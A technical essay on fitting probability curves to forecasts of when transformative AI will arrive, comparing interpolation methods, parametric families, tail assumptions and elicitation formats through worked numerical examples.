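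All three smooth curves have a dip that the forecaster's numbers don't require. A density that never falls can average 0.5% in two successive decades only by staying at 0.5% throughout both. A smooth curve that is higher at year 20 must therefore dip somewhere before then. A higher value is a natural choice there, because the average density changes from 0.5% to 2% at that point. Before reading anything into a dip on a smooth plot, it is worth dividing each increase in the stated probability by the number of years it covers.

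The method can also go wrong at the ends of the curve. For the invented forecaster, the harmonic-mean method gives a peak of 3.5% a year in 2036 and a median in late 2048, three years earlier than straight lines do. It also gives a density of exactly zero at the start of 2062, although nothing in her answers implies that TAI can't arrive then. The method extrapolates the last slope from the final two averages. Here the result is −0.33% a year, and the program replaces negative slopes with zero. The splines library uses a different end rule, which gives 0.7% a year.

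### Requiring a single peak

If the forecaster believes that her density has one peak, the analyst can require the curve to have one. The analyst divides time into short steps, such as quarters, and treats the probability in each step as an unknown. The unknowns must be nonnegative, add up to the stated amount in each period, and never fall before the step chosen as the peak or rise after it. For each possible peak, the analyst picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared changes in slope. Each run is a small quadratic program, which a laptop solves almost instantly. For the forecaster who gave 5%, 10% and 30%, the resulting curve stays at 0.5% a year for twenty years before rising. No single-peaked curve fits Cotra's 2022 numbers.

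Vandenberghe and Grant (2006) published code for a textbook example in which the analyst knows a few facts about a distribution, including that a certain probability lies between 0.3 and 0.4. The code finds the maximum-entropy curve. It also finds the highest and lowest cumulative probability that those facts allow at each point, which shows how much they determine the distribution.

For the invented forecaster, requiring a single peak narrows the possible range for the probability of arrival by the start of 2037 from 10–40% to 20–35%. If the peak is still to come, the density just before 2037 must average at least the 2% a year of the first period. The density just after 2037 must average at least the 1% a year of the last period. The possible range for her median narrows from 2042–2062 to 2042–2052. Straight lines between her points give a median of 2052, the latest possible for any single-peaked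 curve through them.

### Smoothness and a base distribution

Besides passing through the points, a good curve should have tails the analyst can control and a smooth density, preferably with one peak, that does not drop to zero at arbitrary places. The method should follow from some principle and not just from taste. The curve should also be easy to draw random dates from, quick to calculate, and take little space to store. The requirements of smoothness and principle conflict, because maximum entropy is the obvious principle and it produces a density with jumps.

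Penalized monotone splines give up some of the principle to get smoothness. The analyst picks a base distribution, such as a lognormal, with cumulative curve F₀ and density f₀. Each stated date t then becomes a number u = F₀(t) between 0 and 1. The next step is to find a rising curve S on that interval that takes the stated probability at each of those numbers, and the forecast is

F(t) = S(F₀(t)), with density f(t) = f₀(t) × S′(F₀(t))

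If the base already fits, S is the diagonal line S(u) = u and changes nothing. Otherwise the analyst builds S from many short, overlapping polynomial pieces and chooses the combination that minimizes

∫ (S(u) − u)² du + λ ∫ S″(u)² du + μ ∫ S′(u)² du

The first term keeps S near the diagonal, the λ term penalizes bends, and the μ term discourages stretches of zero density. This is again a quadratic program that can be solved quickly, and the base distribution gives some control over the tails. But λ and μ have no natural values. A modest change in these settings can bring back stretches of zero density, and a different base can noticeably change the shape between the points. Most forecasters have no opinion about any of these settings.

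Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making*, also corrects a base distribution, but doesn't require the curve to pass through the stated points. His method multiplies the base density by one plus a weighted sum of polynomials. When there are five or more answers, he recommends choosing the weights to minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the answers plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. He regards an expert's quantiles as a preliminary guess and thinks it makes little sense to fit noisy answers exactly.

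Moderate smoothing can leave a real dip in place when the answers strongly support it. In one of his examples, the answers are seven quantiles from an even mixture of two bell curves whose centers are four standard deviations apart. Starting from a single bell curve, the method recovers both peaks. But any distribution that matches those seven answers must have a dip, so the example doesn't show whether smoothing would erase a dip with weaker support.

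### Interpolating hazard rates or log-time

A forecaster who thinks in terms of risk per year might prefer a constant hazard rate between her stated dates. Each period's hazard is the average hazard from the previous section, and the probability that TAI has not yet arrived shrinks exponentially:

1 − F(t) = (1 − pᵢ₋₁) e^(−hᵢ(t − tᵢ₋₁))

The invented forecaster's hazards are 2.1%, 4.1% and 2.0% a year. Since a constant hazard means a falling density, her density falls from 2.1% to 1.9% a year before 2032, jumps to 3.6%, and then falls again. The low point before the jump is technically a shallow dip. Letting the hazard change gradually avoids the jumps, but any smooth interpolation of the hazard can add wiggles, just as it can for the density.

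Another option is to measure time on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 5 to 10 years counts as much as the step from 20 to 40. This suits people who distinguish 2029 from 2032 but not 2089 from 2092. If g is the density per unit of log-time and t is the number of years from now, the density per calendar year is

f(t) = g(ln t) / t

Because g is divided by t, the calendar density rises only where g grows proportionally faster than t. If g rises by half while the waiting time doubles, the calendar density falls by a quarter. If g then triples over the next doubling, the calendar density rises by half. A curve with a single peak in log-time can therefore dip in calendar years if it climbs slowly at first and then steeply.

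Drawing straight lines in log-time requires a starting date after the forecast, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the invented forecaster's curve starts one year after the forecast, her density in log-time is 6.2, 27.3 and 23.6 percentage points per unit in the three periods, which gives a single peak. In calendar years, her density starts at 6.2% a year, falls to 1.2% by 2032, and then jumps to 5.5%. The high initial value comes entirely from the choice of starting date.

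The table compares four curves through her three answers.

| Method | Probability by start of 2037 | Median | Density before and after start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 25% | start of 2052 | 2.0%, 3.0% |
| Monotone cubic, harmonic-mean slopes | 26% | late 2048 | 2.3%, 2.3% |
| Constant hazard in each period | 27% | start of 2051 | 1.9%, 3.6% |
| Straight lines in log-time | 29% | late 2049 | 1.2%, 5.5% |

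The curves' cumulative probabilities agree to within a few percentage points, while their densities differ by a factor of two or more in places. A funder who wants the probability of arrival by 2037 could therefore use any of the curves, but a logarithmic score, which uses only the density, would differ noticeably between them.

### Curves that come with their own uncertainty

Every method so far produces a single curve, with no indication of how far it might be from the forecaster's beliefs. *Uncertainty in prior elicitations* (Oakley and O'Hagan, 2007) treats the expert's density as unknown and estimates it by Bayesian inference.

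The analyst starts with a rough expectation, for instance that the density resembles a normal curve whose center and spread are unknown. The analyst also assumes that departures from that curve are smooth, so if the expert's density is above it in 2035, it is probably above it in 2036 too. A Gaussian process expresses these assumptions as a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any set of dates are jointly normal. Each stated probability is an area under the density, so it also follows a normal distribution, and standard formulas update the process to match the answers. The analyst then simulates thousands of densities, discards those that go negative, and reports the average with a 95% band around it. When the answers are exact, the band on the cumulative curve has zero width at each stated point and is wider between them.

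The band depends on the starting assumptions, particularly in the tails, where no stated probabilities constrain the curve. In *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley replaced the normal starting curve with a t distribution, which has heavier tails, and let the expert say where the peak is. Knowing the peak could help with arrival dates, since a forecast that "the early 2030s are the most likely time" rules out many curves. A starting curve for arrival dates would also need to give the past zero probability, which an ordinary normal or t curve doesn't.

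Daneshkhah, Hosseinian-Far and colleagues extended the method to rounded answers in *Prior elicitation and evaluation of imprecise judgements for Bayesian analysis*. An expert distributes chips among bins, so with 20 chips every probability is a multiple of 5%. They treat each stated probability as the true one plus an error equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range, and they require the errors to add up to zero. They also describe a version with correlated errors, where an expert who overstates the probability at one value probably overstates it at nearby values too. In that version, even a complete curve drawn by the expert leaves some doubt about what she believes.

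They tested the version with independent errors on a simulated expert whose true distribution was known. With four bins and 10 chips, the 95% interval for the mean of her distribution was 0.040 wide. It shrank to 0.023 with 20 chips and 0.013 with 40. However, all three intervals lie entirely above her true mean of 0.667; the narrowest runs from 0.705 to 0.717. A narrow interval from this method is therefore weak evidence that the curve is right. The error may come from the normal starting curve, which puts some probability above 1, where her true distribution had none.

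### Staying within the rounding

A simpler way to allow for rounding is to replace each stated point with a vertical band covering every probability that rounds to the stated one, and accept any curve that passes through all the bands.

Abbas proves that the maximum-entropy curve between upper and lower limits is the shortest path between them, and compares it to a string threaded between pins at the top and bottom of each band and pulled tight. Davies and Kovac (2004), in *Densities, spectral densities and modality*, use the same taut string to estimate densities from data, relying on the fact that no curve within the limits and with the same end points has fewer peaks. A dip in the string therefore can't be due to rounding alone.

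Cotra's 2022 forecast is a good test. The string runs from 0% in mid-2022 to 60% in mid-2050, and it must stay within a band of 2.5 percentage points either side of each stated probability in between. When pulled tight, it touches the top of the 2030 band and the bottom of the 2040 band, and is straight everywhere else.

| Middle of | Stated | Taut string | String moved to stated values where it touched |
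|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 8.75% | 7.5% |
| 2030 | 15% | 17.5% | 15% |
| 2036 | 35% | 35.5% | 36% |
| 2040 | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 2050 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The string's density is 2.2% a year until 2030, 3% until 2040 and 1.25% after that. It has one peak and three levels, while the original density had five levels. The chance that TAI arrives between 2026 and 2030, if it hasn't arrived before then, is 9.6% with the string, up from 5.6% with the original density.

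Pulling the string tight also flattens the forecast. Davies and Kovac point out that this makes the density too low at peaks and too high at dips. It lowers Cotra's peak from 3.75% a year to 3%. Before reporting a density, they move the string back to the data wherever it touched a limit, which doesn't change the number of peaks. The last column does this for Cotra. Her density becomes 1.9%, 3.5% and 1% a year, and every value is still within its band. This seems the better reading of her forecast, since it keeps her stated numbers for 2030, 2040 and 2050 and changes the other two by no more than rounding could.

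The density still jumps in 2030 and 2040. To get a smooth curve, the analyst can go back to the quadratic program for a single peak and replace each exact probability with its band. The program finds the smoothest single-peaked curve that rounds to the published numbers. Like the string, this curve tends to end up at the edges of the bands, so the bands shouldn't be wider than the forecaster's imprecision. The bands can differ in width. Gosling expects experts to become less precise further into the tails, which is a reason to use wider bands there, and a forecaster who is sure of one number can give it a band of zero width.

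### After the last point

Each method needs an assumption about the years after the last answer. Straight lines need an end date. In the modeling program Analytica, the function for entering a cumulative curve uses monotone cubics by default and offers straight lines as an option. Analytica's *Custom continuous distributions* tells users that the probabilities should run from 0 to 1, so the user has to invent the date when the probability reaches 1. A monotone cubic doesn't define the curve after the last answer, and extending the invented forecaster's last piece beyond 2062 would make her cumulative probability fall. Constant-hazard curves need a hazard rate for those years. With base distributions and Gaussian processes, the starting shape determines most of the tail.

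The R package distfromq draws a monotone cubic curve between the stated quantiles and attaches tails from a family that the user selects. It fits the lower tail to the first two quantiles and the upper tail to the last two. The default family is the normal distribution, which works badly for arrival dates. Its lower tail would put 3.6% of the invented forecaster's probability before 2027, when she made the forecast. A lognormal tail measured from 2027 puts no probability before that date.

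The next table applies several upper tails to her forecast. All of them match her answers of 40% by 2042 and 60% by 2062.

| Assumption after 2062 | Year in which the curve reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| Density stays at 1% a year | 2092 |
| Normal tail | 2102 |
| Hazard stays at 2.0% a year | 2130 |
| Cauchy tail | 2146 |
| Straight line continues in log-time | 2151 |
| Lognormal tail | 2222 |

These dates span 130 years, and her answers give no reason to prefer one to another. Every row also assumes that TAI eventually arrives. With hazard rates, the probability of "never" depends on how fast the hazard declines. For example, if her hazard halves every 20 years after 2062, the probability that TAI never arrives is 22%.

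It is safer to ask for the probability of "never" and fit the curve to the rest. Suppose she says 20%. Dividing her other answers by 0.8 gives 12.5%, 50% and 75%, which are her probabilities assuming TAI does eventually arrive. The analyst fits a curve with a tail to those numbers, then multiplies the whole curve by 0.8. With a lognormal tail, her probability by 2102 is then 72%, compared with 76% if the curve makes no allowance for "never". The gap widens after that, because the first curve levels off at 80% while the second keeps rising towards 100%.

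## Choosing a parametric family

A parametric family is a set of curves that share one formula and differ only in a few adjustable numbers. Unlike interpolation, fitting one often involves an assumption about how TAI comes about. Two or three stated probabilities then determine the whole curve, including the part after the last one, so it matters whether the forecaster would accept that assumption.

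### What the standard formulas assume

In the table, t is the number of years since the forecast and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other letters are adjustable parameters.

| Family | Formula | Hazard rate | Late tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | F = 1 − e^(−ht) | constant | exponential |
| Gamma | f proportional to t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) | rises towards 1/θ if k > 1, falls towards it if k < 1 | exponential |
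| Weibull | F = 1 − e^(−(t/s)^k) | rises without limit if k > 1, falls towards zero if k < 1 | thinner than exponential if k > 1, heavier if k < 1 |
| Lognormal | F = Φ(ln(t/m)/σ) | rises, then falls towards zero | heavier than exponential |
| Log-logistic | F = 1 / (1 + (m/t)^β) | rises, then falls if β > 1; otherwise only falls | power law, t^(−β) |
| Laplace-type | F = 1 − (1 + t/(vN))^(−v) | only falls | power law, t^(−v) |

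The exponential distribution suits a breakthrough that has the same chance of happening each year until it happens, at a rate the forecaster knows. If TAI needs k such breakthroughs in sequence, all with the same rate, the total wait follows a gamma distribution. For k greater than 1, its hazard starts at zero because several steps can't all be finished at once, and it levels off because eventually only the last step is likely to remain.

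A Weibull hazard grows as a power of time, which could describe a research effort that keeps expanding. The Weibull also arises as the distribution of the earliest finish time among many similar, independent attempts.

A lognormal distribution suits a wait that is the product of many independent factors, for example the amount of work left divided by the speed of the work. Uncertainty about orders of magnitude doesn't always make the wait lognormal. If the uncertainty is about how much computation TAI needs, and available computation grows exponentially, each extra factor of ten adds the same number of years, so the arrival date is closer to normal than to lognormal.

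Averaging Weibull distributions over an unknown problem difficulty can give a log-logistic distribution. Suppose the chance of no arrival by time t is e^(−λt^β), where a low λ means a hard problem, and λ itself has an exponential distribution with mean 1/m^β. Averaging over λ gives 1/(1 + (t/m)^β), which is one minus the log-logistic cumulative distribution function. The hazard eventually falls because years without arrival are evidence that the problem is hard.

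### A curve from a record of failure

The Laplace-type curve extends that reasoning. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He treated each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, the classical answer to such problems, begins by treating every value of that chance as equally likely. Applied to AI, it would have given the field a 50% chance of success in its first year and 91% in its first ten. Davidson therefore chose a lower first-trial probability, 1/N, along with a number of "virtual successes", v, that controls how strongly failure counts. After n failed years, the chance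 of success in the next one is

1 / (N + n/v)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the chance of success starts at 1/100. A hundred failures lower it to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

With v = 1, the probability of failing n times in a row is

(N−1)/N × N/(N+1) × … × (N+n−2)/(N+n−1) = (N−1)/(N+n−1)

so half the probability falls in the first N − 1 years. Davidson's central value for N was 300. After 64 failures, that gave a 1 in 364 chance for the next year and about 4% by 2036.

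Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on whether a trial is a year or a month. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this problem by replacing the trials with a constant but unknown rate. If an event hasn't happened in T years, the chance under their rule that it won't happen in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). This is the Laplace-type curve with v = 1 and N = T, and it is also a log-logistic with β = 1. The median further wait equals the wait so far, and the 90% point is nine times as long. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period is still short.

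The density of a Laplace-type curve is always highest on the first day. Davidson listed the curve's near-term predictions as a weakness, since the best AI systems of 2021 were far less capable than AGI. The curve would also fail to reflect evidence that AGI was close. For a forecast made in 2026, its shape is more useful than its probabilities.

He also varied the shape. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system, so trials come faster when spending grows faster. If n(t) is the number of trials by year t and G is the curve over trials, then

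F(t) = G(n(t)), with density f(t) = g(n(t)) × n′(t)

where g is the slope of G. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 15% with computation, because he expected computation to grow quickly. A spending boom that ends can produce a hump in calendar time even though G has none.

In another version, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own Laplace-type curve. The probability that all m are complete is the product of their separate probabilities. If each is t/(t + T), then

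F(t) = (t/(t + T))^m

The hazard now starts near zero, rises, then slowly falls. Davidson found this more intuitive because AGI seemed more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957.

### Two answers, very different tails

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% within 5 years and 50% within 20. Her average hazard is 2.1% a year for the first five years and 3.9% for the next fifteen, and this rise rules out two families. An exponential with a 20-year median gives 16% at 5 years. A Laplace-type curve with v = 1 and the same median gives 20%, and no value of v fits both of her probabilities, because the curve's hazard can't rise.

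The other families can match both answers. The last row of the table uses five requirements, each with a median of about three years. It matches her median and gives 9.7% at 5 years.

| Family | Year of 90% | Year of 99% | Hazard at year 20 | Hazard at year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 1.36 | 48 | 81 | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| Gamma, k = 1.52 | 53 | 95 | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.08 | 80 | 248 | 3.7% | 2.6% |
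| Log-logistic, β = 1.58 | 80 | 363 | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Five requirements | 140 | about 1,480 | 3.2% | 1.7% |

All five curves put the probability of TAI by year 10 between 24% and 27%. They differ later because each formula implies something different if TAI still hasn't arrived after 50 years. Under the Weibull, TAI is then more likely to arrive soon than at any earlier point, while under the lognormal the long wait is a sign that the problem is hard. The two stated probabilities don't show which formula is right.

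Those answers come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which asked half of the researchers who got its HLMI question for the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The 50-year answer is close to the 90% points of the Weibull and the gamma (the family AI Impacts fitted to each person's answers) and 30 years earlier than the lognormal's. But three medians needn't describe any one respondent's beliefs, and 50 is a round number, so this answer is better evidence against the lognormal than for the Weibull in particular.

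### Why a third answer usually misses

Two answers give two equations, which is just enough to determine two adjustable numbers. The third answer has to fall wherever the resulting curve happens to go. For the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, a simple ratio shows how far off it is:

(ln t₉₀ − ln t₅₀) / (ln t₅₀ − ln t₁₀)

Changing m shifts a lognormal in log-time and changing σ stretches it, but this ratio stays at exactly 1. The ratio is also 1 for every log-logistic, and it is 0.64 for every Weibull. The gamma's ratio depends on k and is 0.70 for the curve in the table. For the survey medians, the ratio is 0.66.

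*Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) says that analysts commonly ask for three quantiles and then fit a normal or lognormal distribution, even though each has only two parameters. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (Pitcan, 2026) says the usual fitting method is to minimize the squared differences between the stated and fitted cumulative probabilities.

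For the invented forecaster who gives 10% by 2032, 40% by 2042 and 60% by 2062, the best-fitting Weibull gives 14%, 35% and 62%, and the best-fitting lognormal gives 12%, 37% and 62%. The Weibull raises her probability for the first five years by more than two fifths. That might be acceptable if she was only guessing, but the change came from the formula, so she should at least see it.

### Families that pass through more points

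A quantile-parameterized distribution takes the stated dates and probabilities as its inputs, so its curve passes through them. Most of these distributions are easiest to write as a quantile function Q(u), which gives the date for each cumulative probability u.

The metalog, which Thomas Keelin introduced in 2016, starts from the logistic distribution. Its quantile function is μ + s × logit(u), where logit(u) = ln(u/(1 − u)). Keelin let the center μ and the scale s change with u, which gives

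Q(u) = a₁ + a₂ logit(u) + a₃ (u − ½) logit(u) + a₄ (u − ½) + a₅ (u − ½)² + …

For arrival dates, the formula should give ln t instead of t, so that no probability falls before the forecast. The formula is linear in the unknown a's, so each stated point gives one linear equation. If there are as many terms as points, solving these equations gives a curve that passes through every point. Least squares gives an approximate fit when there are fewer terms.

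The solution may not be a valid probability distribution, though. Dates must get later as the probability rises, so Q′(u) has to be positive everywhere. For three terms fitted to the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, this requires the median to lie between about one sixth and five sixths of the way from the 10% date to the 90% date. Answers of 5, 10 and 50 years are coherent but don't meet this condition, since the median is only a ninth of the way along. On a log scale it is 30% of the way, and the fit works. With more terms, the conditions become complicated and the analyst has to check the curve numerically.

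Passing the check isn't enough either. A five-term log metalog fits Cotra's five probabilities from 2022 exactly, and Q′ is positive throughout. But the curve puts 1% of its probability in the first two days after the forecast. Its density then falls, climbs to a peak of almost 9% a year in 2036, and drops to 1.8% by 2040. The cumulative probability doesn't reach 90% until after the year 4000. The extra terms make the curve flexible enough to match her numbers, but also allow it to have peaks that she never described.

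For exactly three quantiles placed evenly around the median, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, there is a safer choice. Christopher Hadlock and Eric Bickel's Johnson-based distribution bends a lognormal until it fits:

t = θ exp(λ sinh(asinh(δz) + asinh(nδc)))

Here z is the standard normal quantile for u, and c is its value at the upper stated probability, which is 1.28 for 90%. Short formulas give θ, λ, δ and n from the stated dates. For the survey medians, θ = 50, λ = 1.20, δ = 0.59 and n = −1. The method works for any three dates in increasing order. If the dates are evenly spaced on a log scale, the result is an ordinary lognormal.

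Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, use a shifted log-logistic, whose quantile function is

t = M + (σ/γ) × ((u/(1 − u))^γ − 1)

where M is the median. If L and U are the 10% and 90% dates, γ is ln((U − M)/(M − L)) / ln 9, and σ follows from either date. The formula is convenient but awkward for arrivals, because the curve has an end point at

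(LU − M²) / (L + U − 2M)

For the survey medians, the curve's earliest possible arrival is ten years before the survey, so it puts 3% of its probability on dates already past. Fitting the curve to ln t fixes this but creates a latest possible arrival, about 298 years away. Wilson and colleagues think a similar end point caused an odd lower tail in one of their results.

All three of the following curves match 5, 20 and 50 years.

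| Curve | Probability by year 10 | Year of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson-based | 25% | 85 |
| Shifted log-logistic | 22% | 118 |
| Three-term log metalog | 24% | 122 |

The third answer removes the disagreement about the 90% point, but disagreement remains further out. Perepolkin and colleagues suggest asking the expert for an additional, more extreme quantile. If the curve's tail is too thin, the analyst can switch to a related family with a heavier tail. They advise against some of the heaviest-tailed families, because these can produce an unexpected spike in density near the lower limit. The stated dates determine that limit. For the survey medians it is again ten years before the survey, so the spike would fall on dates already past.

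Most of these families can't be fitted to the invented forecaster's answers, because they require probabilities spaced evenly around 50%, and hers are 10%, 40% and 60%. A three-term log metalog can be fitted to them and puts her median in early 2049, but it doesn't reach 90% until about 2520.

### Mixtures

A mixture averages two or more curves:

F(t) = w F₁(t) + (1 − w) F₂(t)

A mixture is the right form for a forecaster who can describe two distinct scenarios. Suppose she gives even odds that current methods are enough. If they are, she expects TAI in about 4 years, and if not, in about 20. With a lognormal for each scenario and σ = 0.6, the 80% ranges are roughly 2 to 9 years and 9 to 43 years. The combined density peaks early and then declines steadily, with no dip, even though the ranges don't overlap. Reducing σ to 0.5 produces only a tiny dip, in which the density falls to 2.2% a year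 around year 11 and rises to 2.3% around year 15. As with the two bell curves considered for Cotra's forecast, the dip is marked only if the forecaster is confident about the timing of each scenario.

Fitting a mixture to a forecaster's overall probabilities is risky. A mixture of two lognormals has five parameters, including the weight, so with five or fewer stated probabilities the fit can often turn a rounding error into a narrow early component that looks like a scenario. I would trust a second component only if the forecaster can say what happens in it and gives its probability and dates without looking at the fitted curve. This is easier on platforms such as Metaculus that let forecasters enter the components themselves.

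A mixture has no humps if the density of each component only falls, as with exponentials and Laplace-type curves, because the density of the mixture then only falls too. Davidson's central estimate is also a mixture. It uses a single first-trial probability, 1/300 per calendar year, and divides its weight among three definitions of a trial, two starting dates (1956 and 2000) and the possibility that AGI is impossible.

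He also shows why the weights must change as time passes. If first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 get equal weight in 1956, their weights by 2020 should be about 7%, 36% and 56%, because the higher probabilities made success before then more likely and it didn't happen. Equal weights would give a 9.5% probability of success by 2036, while the updated weights give 5.4%.

### Adding a probability of never

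Every family in the first table eventually reaches 100%. Written as a formula, the earlier adjustment for "never" is

F(t) = p G(t)

where p is the probability that TAI ever arrives and G is the curve for its date if it does.

This changes the tail a great deal. With the earlier answers of 10% within 5 years and 50% within 20, and a 20% chance of never, G has to pass through 12.5% at 5 years and 62.5% at 20, which are the stated probabilities divided by 0.8. Under the Weibull, 90% of the arrivals now come within 36 years instead of 48, and under the lognormal within 50 instead of 80. The original fits had longer tails because they treated arrival as certain and so spread the probability of "never" over late dates.

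The hazard also changes, to p g(t) / (1 − p G(t)), where g is the slope of G. The denominator can't fall below 1 − p, so the hazard eventually falls toward zero even if G is a Weibull with a rising hazard.

As a result, probabilities stated for early years can hardly distinguish a long tail from a chance that transformative AI never arrives. The Weibull with a 20% chance of never stays within about two percentage points of the plain lognormal for the first 50 years. By year 200, the lognormal has reached 98%, while the Weibull has leveled off at 80%. The forecaster therefore has to supply p directly.

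The invented forecaster's three answers don't determine p, the probability that TAI ever arrives. A lognormal multiplied by p = 0.675 passes exactly through all three and implies a 32% chance that TAI never comes. The log metalog also passes through all three, but it implies that TAI will certainly come eventually. If she puts the chance of "never" at 20%, a log metalog for G, the distribution of arrival dates given that TAI does arrive, puts 90% of the arrivals before about 2118. Most of the earlier tail, which ran to 2520, was an artifact of leaving "never" out.

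Davidson tested his other inputs by looking at how the probability that AGI is impossible would grow. If it was 20% in 1956 and the first-trial probability was 1/20, then 64 years of failure would raise it to 52%. He found that implausibly large, and took it as a strong reason to prefer a lower first-trial probability.

### Choosing in practice

The curve must first match the forecaster's answers to within her own imprecision, and then its density and hazard must make sense to her. The invented forecaster's average hazard rises from 2.1% to 4.1% a year and then falls to 2.0%, but a Weibull hazard can't rise and then fall. The best-fitting Weibull has k = 0.94, so its density is highest on the day of the forecast, which she never suggested. A lognormal hazard does at least rise and then fall.

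After fitting one family, it is worth fitting a second, preferably one with a different kind of tail, and comparing the two on the numbers that someone will use.

| Curve for the invented forecaster | By start of 2037 | Median | Year of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, least squares | 26% | 2051 | about 2115 |
| Lognormal, least squares | 26% | 2050 | about 2160 |
| Log metalog, exact | 28% | 2049 | about 2520 |
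| Lognormal with p = 0.675, exact | 27% | 2048 | none |

An analyst could report a probability of about 27% by 2037 and a median around 2050, since even the poor fits agree on those. She should be more cautious about the peak density, and she shouldn't report a 90% date unless she is also willing to estimate how likely TAI is never to arrive and how late it could plausibly arrive if it does.

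## Experiments on how to ask and what tool to give

Curve fitting takes the forecaster's answers as given, but those answers depend partly on how the question is asked. Researchers have compared question formats for decades, mostly on quantities such as temperatures, household incomes and football scores, because they can soon check the true values. The experiments described here don't test forecasts of events that may be decades away. The same kinds of distortion probably affect forecasts of arrival dates, though their sizes may differ.

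### Fixing the years or fixing the probabilities

A fixed-value question is the equivalent of a fixed-year question for quantities other than dates. Whether a question fixes the value or the probability matters in AI forecasting, where researchers' answers to fixed-year questions imply later dates than answers to fixed-probability questions do.

Hora, Hora and Dodd (1992), in *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables*, tested the two approaches on scientists and engineers who were training to assess the risks of nuclear power stations. The experts gave distributions for facts from an almanac. According to a review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, each expert answered half the questions by giving probabilities for set intervals and the other half by bisection. In bisection, the expert first names a value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall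 short of, then splits each half in the same way. The two methods did about equally well, though bisection gave slightly better calibration, and the experts were overconfident with both.

Earlier studies had strongly favored fixed values. Hora and colleagues attributed the disagreement to differences in how the studies obtained the end points of the distributions. They also found some evidence that logarithmic scales improve calibration. For arrival dates, a logarithmic scale would mean offering 5, 10, 20 and 40 years from now instead of evenly spaced years.

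The NRC review also describes a study in which Murphy and Winkler asked weather forecasters for distributions of daily high and low temperatures. Forecasters who gave quantiles were very well calibrated, while those who gave probabilities for fixed intervals around their median were rather poorly calibrated. So it was still unclear which method was better when Abbas, Budescu and colleagues ran another comparison in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008).

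In the fixed-probability method, participants compared the quantity with a probability wheel, a disk on which a colored sector represents a set chance, and looked for the value at which the two chances seemed equal. In the fixed-value method, participants judged the probability of a given value. The fixed-value method had a slight but consistent advantage. Answers were more often in a possible order, and the resulting quantiles were more accurate and more precise. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

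In 2024, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues favored the fixed-probability format in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, five of which contained forecasting questions. One question was about the closing value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on May 31, 2024. In the fixed-value format, participants divided 100% among five bins, from below 80 rubles to 95 or more. In the fixed-probability format, they gave the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

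Each person answered the same two sets of six questions in the first and last forecasting surveys, but with the formats swapped, so their two scores in any one format came from different questions. The correlation between people's accuracy in the two surveys was .58 for quantiles and .26 for bins. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in quantile accuracy in the first and last surveys, but only 17% of the variation in bin accuracy. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with test length, matching the quantile correlation would take about four times as many bin questions.

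Zhu and colleagues used simulated data to explain the gap. When the outcome falls about where most people expected, the scores for bins are mostly good and close together. When it falls far away, only poor forecasters who happened to put an extreme probability in the right place can get a perfect score. Scores for bins therefore contain less information about who forecasts well.

This is compatible with the result from Abbas and colleagues, who measured how good the answers were, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured how consistently people differed from one another. Suppose two forecasters both put 80% on the bin from 90 to 95 rubles and agree about the other bins, but one has a median of 91 and the other a median of 94. If the dollar closes at 91, they get the same score for their bins but can get different scores for their quantiles. The bins may still have captured both people's beliefs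 accurately.

Some participants gave quantiles that didn't rise with the probability. A few reversed the order, and others entered numbers that rose and then fell, as if describing the height of a bell curve. The revised version of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports that errors and signs of confusion were more common with quantiles than with bins. Such confusion could explain some of the high correlation, since someone who misunderstands the question in one survey may misunderstand it in another and score badly both times.

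An analyst who wants to draw a curve from one forecaster's answers has a slight reason to specify the years and ask for the probability of arrival by each. Someone choosing which forecasters to consult about AI, based on their record on short-term questions, has a stronger reason to ask for quantiles. In either case, software can reject answers that are out of order.

### Asking for quantiles without mentioning probability

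People can also give quantiles without knowing that they are doing so. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, asked for single-number predictions and varied the cost of being wrong in each direction. Suppose a prediction x costs a for every unit by which it is too low and b for every unit by which it is too high. Raising x slightly saves a if the truth lies above it, which has probability 1 − F(x), and costs b if the truth lies below. At the best prediction the two balance:

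a(1 − F(x)) = bF(x), so F(x) = a / (a + b)

If the penalty for overestimating is three times the penalty for underestimating, the best prediction is the 25% quantile. If the penalties are equal, it is the median, and if they are reversed, it is the 75% quantile.

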